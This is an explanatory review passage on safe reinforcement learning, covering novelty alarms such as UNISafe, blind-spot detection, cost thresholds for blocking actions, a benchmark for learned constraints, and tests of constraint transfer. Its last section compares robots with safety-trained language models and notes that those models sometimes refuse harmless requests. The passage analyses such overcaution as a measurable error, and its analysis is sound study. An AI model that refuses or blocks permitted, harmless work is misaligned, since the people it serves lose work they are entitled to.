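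In one test, a simulated car learned from 1,000 safe trips that never entered the forbidden strips along two sides of the map, so the hazard was absent from the data. The table compares methods for detecting the hazard. The miss rate is the share of unsafe states that a method rated safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that it rated unsafe.

| Alarm based on | Misses | False alarms | Runs that stayed safe |
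|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, noise removed (UNISafe) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| The same, threshold 0.3 higher | 56.1% | 1.3% | not reported |
| The same, threshold 0.3 lower | 3.3% | 14.8% | not reported |
| Disagreement between average predictions | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |

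These are good results for a hazard the learner had never encountered, but they depend heavily on the threshold. The test also suited the method, because the dangerous region was the unfamiliar one. In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map, and the area outside the map was unfamiliar but safe. To prevent excessive caution, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the unfamiliarity penalty outside the map. A robot in a new building would not know which unfamiliar places are safe, so it could not apply this fix.

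The alarm helps less when the training data includes failures. In a version of the obstacle task with no failures in training, UNISafe averaged 84 per cent accuracy over safe and unsafe states, while an otherwise similar filter without the alarm averaged 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When the researchers added 1,000 random trips, some of which hit the obstacle, both filters reached 97 per cent.

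A harder simulation shows the downside of caution more clearly. A robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data included failures, so the simulation tested the effect of incomplete learning about a familiar hazard. Each row gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
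|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

If the alarm also reacts to ordinary noise, failures fall slightly further, but the filter becomes over-conservative and the arm leaves more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished. With UNISafe itself, the arm finishes more tasks than it would without a filter, so caution need not reduce task completion when a failure also ends the task.

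On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with a filter that covered only known failures. UNISafe let the arm continue when a block had a new colour, because the models' predictions still agreed, and halted it when the scene looked very different. They caution that the method doesn't guarantee safety, assumes a familiar starting state, and can rely on wrong predictions even in situations it classifies as familiar.

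Results from 2026 are less encouraging about finding a better signal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of a step with that of its reverse would reveal novelty, and found no additional advantage in detection. The paper also recommends testing alarms on kinds of anomaly that their developers haven't worked with, because developers can otherwise tune an alarm to the published examples. Learned hazard predictors also make errors. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) checked a hazard critic on actions that the paper's trained policies took, and found that the critic rated a non-negligible share of the unsafe ones as safe.

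Even an accurate alarm can be a nuisance if real hazards are rare. If one place in 1,000 were dangerous and the alarm had UNISafe's rates from the first driving test, only about one alarm in 73 would be real. People may start to ignore such an alarm, a risk also noted in the 2026 study of reversed steps. An alarm for novelty alone would be worse in a new building, where nearly every floor is unfamiliar at first. A robot that stopped at each one would again be limited to what the demonstrations covered.

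### Finding what the robot cannot perceive

Alarms based on novelty or uncertainty cannot detect a hazard that the system cannot tell apart from something familiar. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) explains that novelty detection needs features that distinguish new from old, and that uncertainty estimates mislead when those features are missing. In its example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances perceives an ambulance as a big white car. It drives on with full confidence instead of pulling over, and further training in that simulator would not change this.

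The same group had introduced the problem two years earlier in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines a blind spot as an observation for which the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. The method needs feedback in the target environment from a person or system that perceives what the agent doesn't. A person can watch the agent and correct it, or demonstrate the task while the agent compares its own choices with the person's.

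Both kinds of feedback are ambiguous. If the person stops the robot at one black patch, black patches are a blind spot, but if the person lets it cross, the next patch could still be a stairwell. If one patch in 50 is a stairwell, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 crossings include none. Demonstrations add a second ambiguity, because the person may turn left where the robot would have turned right, even though both are safe.

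The method combines these labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which starts with a guess about which observations are blind spots. It estimates how common blind spots are and how often each kind of observation receives each label, then uses these estimates to revise the guess, repeating until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose 10 per cent of observations are blind spots and a person objects at a blind spot 20 per cent of the time. After ten crossings without an objection, the probability of a blind spot is about 1 per cent. If the robot has only demonstrations, and its choice differs from the person's 20 per cent of the time at blind spots and 10 per cent of the time in safe places, a single difference raises the probability from 10 to only 18 per cent.

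A classifier then extends the labels to unlabeled observations. Blind spots are rare, so the method trains the classifier on extra copies of them and then adjusts its threshold to match their estimated frequency.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple games. In Catcher, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit and couldn't distinguish a new, harmful kind. In Flappy Bird, it couldn't tell copper pipes, which it should approach low, from steel ones. A program simulated the person, and the table gives the results when it objected only to serious mistakes. The F1 score combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. In Flappy Bird, the agent asked for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot.

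| Feedback | F1 on new observations, Catcher | Reward, Flappy Bird | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements at random states | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

In Flappy Bird, the agent recovered more than half of the lost reward by asking a person for corrections at one step in seven. But when the person reviewed each difference in the demonstrations and cleared the harmless ones, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The review had cleared the opening moves, so the agent didn't ask there, flew high, and reached a dangerous region that the demonstrations didn't cover. Without the review, the agent wrongly treated many harmless differences as warnings,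 and these spurious hazards kept it out of that region.

Corrections leave a similar gap, because the person stops the agent before it gets close to the danger. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this by using a learned model of the game to extend each correction to the states that would have followed. In Catcher, this brought the agent's reward close to what it earned after training on data from unsupervised runs that reached danger.

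They also replaced the perfect demonstrator with one that chose at random among acceptable actions. The chance that the method rated a random blind spot as riskier than a random safe state then rose from 60 to 96 per cent. Yet the agent's reward in Catcher fell from 45 to −10, because the method underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked for help about half as often. When the researchers used a third of the feedback for perfect demonstrations, to estimate that frequency, and the rest for varied ones, the agent did much better than with varied demonstrations alone.

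All this assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the size of an ambulance. If stairwells occur only at the ends of corridors, the delivery robot can learn to ask about black patches there and drive over the rest. If stairwells correlate with nothing it can perceive, it has to ask about every black patch, even the mats, or risk driving into a stairwell.

The lasting solution is to give the robot the missing feature. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations to identify features that a person relies on and the agent lacks, then hand control to whichever of the two is better placed to act. Feedback can also come from a machine with different sensors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would detect the drop that the delivery robot's camera can't distinguish from a mat.

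## Which error costs more, and how both are measured

A robot that can't tell a black mat from an open stairwell can either stop at every black patch or keep driving and sometimes fall. If one patch in 50 is a stairwell, the better choice depends on how much worse a fall is than a needless stop.

### The threshold for blocking an action

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is dangerous. Let $H$ be the harm if the robot takes a dangerous action, and $W$ the loss if it avoids a safe one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of $pH$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$. The robot should therefore block the action when

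$$pH>(1-p)W,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{W}{H+W}.$$

For the black patches, $p$ is 0.02, so the robot should stop if a fall is more than 49 times as bad as a needless stop.

After 20 trips along B, the Bayesian learner gave a 23 per cent probability that the storeroom was forbidden. If the harm is 100 and needless avoidance loses 5, the threshold is $5/105$, or 4.8 per cent, and the robot should stay out. If the harm is only 10, the threshold is 33 per cent and the robot should deliver the parcel. Harm is net of any reward the robot still earns, so the earlier penalty of 20 with a reward of 5 counts as a harm of 15.

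Much of the dispute between the four views is about how bad each error is. If a missed hazard is so harmful that almost any doubt justifies blocking, it makes sense to allow only what the experts have shown to be safe. Leaving the storeroom open makes sense if the harm is modest, which means below 45 when the prior probability is 10 per cent and the avoidance cost is 5. A failure predictor with a fixed threshold of 0.1, like SQRL's, implies that a failure is nine times as bad as a needless detour, regardless of what the robot is carrying or where it is going.

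The views also disagree about the probabilities. If the expert is optimal, the storeroom's probability should have stayed at 10 per cent instead of rising to 23. With an avoidance cost of 5, this difference changes the robot's decision only if the harm is between about 17 and 45.

The costs also depend on how long a decision lasts. Suppose the storeroom needs a parcel on each of the next 100 days, and one visit is enough to show whether it is safe. Staying out for good then costs 500 if the room is safe, while trying it once costs 100 if the room is dangerous. The threshold rises from 4.8 to 83 per cent, so the robot should try the room. A rule that is sensible for a single delivery can therefore be far too cautious as a permanent constraint. (This assumes that 100 covers all the damage. If the robot could injure someone, the harm would be much higher.)

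### When refusing is itself dangerous

The formula assumes that avoiding a real danger has no cost, but a robot that refuses one action has to do something else, which may also be dangerous. Suppose a car detects something in its lane that has a 23 per cent chance of being a solid obstacle ($p=0.23$), and hitting an obstacle has a cost of 100. If braking hard has an expected cost of $B$ whether or not the obstacle is real, the car should brake hard when $100p>B$. On an empty road $B$ might be 5, so the threshold is 5 per cent and the car should brake hard. In dense traffic, where another car may hit it from behind, $B$ might be 40, so the threshold is 40 per cent and the car should not brake hard.

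In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a car in a motorway simulation under a known rule to keep a minimum distance from other cars. Drivers are often advised to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at the typical speed of 30 m/s. When the minimum was 60 metres, or even 40, the car often drove off the road to keep its distance, so the researchers settled on 20 metres. Since the car was trained under the known rule, a learner that recovered the 60-metre rule perfectly would have had the same problem.

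### What each measure leaves out

Studies usually judge a learned constraint by training an agent to obey it, then measuring the agent's reward and how often it breaks the true constraint. Both measures are needed because a parked robot never breaks the true constraint, so the violation rate alone can't distinguish a good learned constraint from one that forbids everything.

Feasible reward combines the two. Liu and colleagues define it as the reward an agent collects before its first violation, but their captions describe it as the reward from trajectories without violations. A run that earns 99 before breaking the constraint on its last step scores 99 under the definition and nothing under the captions. Their results fit the definition better, since one method broke the constraint in every run of a pendulum task and still scored 0.85.

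Under that definition, the only penalty for a violation is the reward the agent would have earned afterwards. A fall on the last step of a delivery is barely penalized, however much damage it does. Researchers therefore need to report the violation rate as well, so that readers can decide how much weight to give violations.

Comparing the learned constraint directly with the true one avoids this problem but has others. One common score divides the overlap between the two forbidden regions by their combined area. If ten cells are dangerous, a constraint that forbids those ten and ten safe ones scores 0.5, but so does one that makes the opposite error and forbids only five of the dangerous cells. Accuracy is a worse measure, because in a building with 1,000 cells, ten of them dangerous, a constraint that forbids nothing is 99 per cent accurate.

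A study should report separately what share of safe places the constraint forbids and what share of dangerous places it allows. These shares still count every place equally, although a mistake about a doorway may matter more than one about a corner. Zhang and colleagues report both the share of steps their constraint allows and the resulting agent's violations, so readers can see both errors in the same robot.

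### A benchmark for learned constraints

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested ICRL on their own environments. Liu and colleagues built a common benchmark with five simulated robots and a motorway simulation based on recordings of German traffic. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so the team added constraints and trained artificial experts with access to them. For the standard tests, they kept only the expert trajectories without violations. They also chose limits that an unconstrained agent would break to earn more reward.

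The table compares MECL and VICRL with two simpler methods, GACL and BC2L, which resemble the GAIL and classifier baselines in the earlier transfer experiment. Each cell gives the violation rate, then the average feasible reward.

| Method | Ant, position limit | Walker, position limit | Motorway, distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 28.4 | 19% / −17.0 |
| BC2L | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 48.7 | 33% / 3.8 |
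| MECL | 0% / 8,546 | 19% / 126.8 | 41% / 2.2 |
| VICRL | 2% / 13,670 | 7% / 93.4 | 31% / 4.6 |

GACL has the lowest violation rate, or ties for it, in every column of this table, but it earned the least reward in all three tasks. In the Ant task, it earned little more than half of VICRL's reward. On the motorway, its car also left the road significantly more often than the other methods' cars. The violation rate excludes these departures because it counts only violations of the distance limit.

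The Walker results show how the choice of method can depend on how harmful a violation is. If each run with a violation causes an extra harm of $h$, MECL's average score is $126.8-0.19h$, VICRL's is $93.4-0.07h$ and BC2L's is 48.7. MECL is best if $h$ is below about 280, VICRL is best between about 280 and 640, and BC2L is best above that. In practice, the averages are too uncertain to rank the methods this way, because VICRL's standard deviation was about as large as its average.

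The pendulum task is a good test of both errors because the safe, high-reward region is very narrow. A cart balances a pole and earns 1 per step to the left of −0.01, but positions at or to the left of −0.015 are forbidden. If the constraint is slightly too strict, the cart loses most of its reward, and if it is slightly too lax, the cart breaks the limit. All four methods did badly. Even the best, VICRL, broke the limit in 39 per cent of runs and had a feasible reward of 6.6, less than the 10 a cart would have earned by staying at or to the right of 0 for all 100 steps.

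On small grid maps, the researchers could see the learned constraints and found errors that testing the agents' behaviour alone would have missed. Three of the four methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were too large in most settings. MECL and VICRL both include a term that discourages large constraints, but it had little effect.

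Adding noise to the robots' movements sometimes reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, because the learned constraints became stricter. Liu and colleagues describe this as a benefit, but that depends on how much the stricter constraints reduce reward.

The benchmark tests each constraint in the environment where the method learned it, so it doesn't measure transfer. Yue and colleagues observed in 2025 that most work on ICRL did the same, and that transfer to new environments remained largely unexplored. In their survey of ICRL, Liu and colleagues add that most tests use simulations, and that there is little research on how learned constraints generalise to real-world control.

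### Comparing the constraint with its alternatives

An engineer who wants to reuse a constraint can run a simulation of the new building with three robots. One has the carried-over constraint, one has no constraint, and one has a constraint learned in the new building. Suppose that each receives 100 orders, with these results:

| Constraint | Delivered | Fell | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 |
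| Carried over | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Learned in the new building | 90 | 2 | 8 |

If the reward for a delivery is 5 and the penalty for a fall is $h$, the robot without a constraint scores $350-30h$ and the robot with the carried-over constraint scores $250-5h$. Transfer is negative if the penalty is less than 4 and positive if it is more, so the same experiment can support either conclusion.

If a fall subtracts 100 from the score, the carried-over constraint raises the score from −2,650 to −250. But a parked robot would score 0, so the constraint still isn't good enough to use. The third robot scores 250, which shows that the building isn't too dangerous for deliveries. Without that comparison, the engineer couldn't tell whether the 45 refusals were over-conservatism or good judgement.

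The engineer also needs tasks that played no part in learning the constraint. The constraint should stay fixed while the robot learns a new policy for each task, because a reused policy might avoid a place due to its earlier training rather than the constraint. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) test transfer this way in *ILCL*. Their method learns constraints as logical formulas, such as a rule that one condition must hold until another becomes true, then trains a new policy under the formula in each new setting. It outperformed other methods at learning and transferring constraints in four simulated tasks. The researchers also transferred a constraint to a real robot that had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it, including when the hole was tilted in a way the robot had not encountered.

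An engineer can read such a formula and see whether it refers to signs or water, which is much harder with a neural network. The method favours short formulas, but that wouldn't help it choose between signs and water, because a rule against signs is as short as a rule against water.

The choice of held-out tasks matters as much as their number. Some tasks must send the robot to places that the expert had no reason to visit, such as the storeroom. The number of tasks limits how much passing them all can prove. If a robot fails on a share $q$ of tasks, the chance that it passes $n$ random ones is $(1-q)^n$. A robot that fails 9.5 per cent of tasks therefore has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30 in a row, and one that fails 1 per cent has the same chance of passing about 300.

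### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether the constraint relies on signs or water, the engineer can change one and not the other. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automates part of this test for ordinary reinforcement-learning policies in four steps.

1. It finds critical states, where the agent expects more future reward than in any state it could reach in one step.
2. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value, which breaks the feature's usual correlation with the others. It keeps only changes that lead to novel states. With the settings in the paper, these are states that occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience.
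3. It runs the agent for a few steps from the altered state. It also runs other policies, each trained with some of the features hidden.
4. If the agent fails but one of the other policies does well, the method reports causal confusion and suggests the features that the successful policy used.

The comparison in the last step matters because a change can make the task impossible. If every policy fails, the agent's failure isn't evidence that it relied on the wrong feature.

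Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on agents they had deliberately trained to be confused. In one task, a taxi relied on a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and ignored the destination itself. The method examined 16 critical states, with about nine altered versions of each, and reported confusion in the four where the taxi might drop off a passenger. It reported no confusion where the taxi picked passengers up, because the destination doesn't matter there.

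In a traffic task, a car copied the vehicle in front and ignored the traffic light. The method found confusion in one of two critical states, the one where the light was red but the vehicle in front drove on. The researchers then retrained both agents to use the suggested features in the problem states. The method found no further confusion, but in the traffic task the repeat check covered only one critical state.

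The traffic task also shows why an engineer can't simply delete a misleading feature. The car should ignore the vehicle in front when deciding whether to stop at a red light, but it needs to watch that vehicle to avoid hitting it. Without the feature, the car would miss the risk of a collision instead of the red light.

The method would need changes before it could check a learned constraint. It looks for critical states where the agent's estimated reward is high, but a spurious hazard is a place the agent avoids, so the search could easily miss it. An engineer would do better to test places just inside and outside the forbidden region. For the delivery robot, that means using the constraint to score a dry floor with a sign and a wet floor without one. The scores would show which feature the constraint uses, but the engineer would still need a realistic simulation or an expert to find out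 which feature is dangerous.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory. They examined the problem states by hand and considered only four combinations of features in the taxi task and three in the traffic task. With 20 features, there would be about a million combinations. They suggest that a fully automated version could check knowledge before transfer.

### Changing the dynamics and adding hazards

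The engineer should also vary the robot's brakes, its load and the floor's friction, because a learned constraint can depend on the source robot's dynamics, as Qadri and colleagues showed.

A single rule can make both errors as conditions change. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a fixed minimum distance between cars may be too conservative in some conditions and dangerously lax in others. If two seconds is the right gap, a fixed distance of 40 metres is twice what a car needs at 10 m/s and 20 metres too short at 30 m/s. Testing only at 20 m/s, where 40 metres is exactly right, would reveal neither error.

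Finally, the engineer can add things that the source task lacked, which should include both harmless ones, such as a new carpet, and hazards, such as an open edge. A robot that stops at both may be reacting only to novelty, and one that crosses both has no protection against the new hazard. As with novelty alarms, someone other than the developers should choose the additions, though the test will still cover only hazards that somebody thought of.

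### The comparison with language models

A language model trained for safety can also make both errors, by refusing a harmless request or answering a dangerous one. Developers need to measure both, since a model that refused everything would never give a dangerous answer. But a language model's errors don't show how often a robot with an inferred constraint will make the corresponding ones, because the two are trained differently. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, some developers train language models with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost model learned from people's preferences between answers. ICRL instead infers a constraint from the rewards that an expert gave up. The survey proposes inferring constraints for language models directly from observed data, without preferences, as future research.
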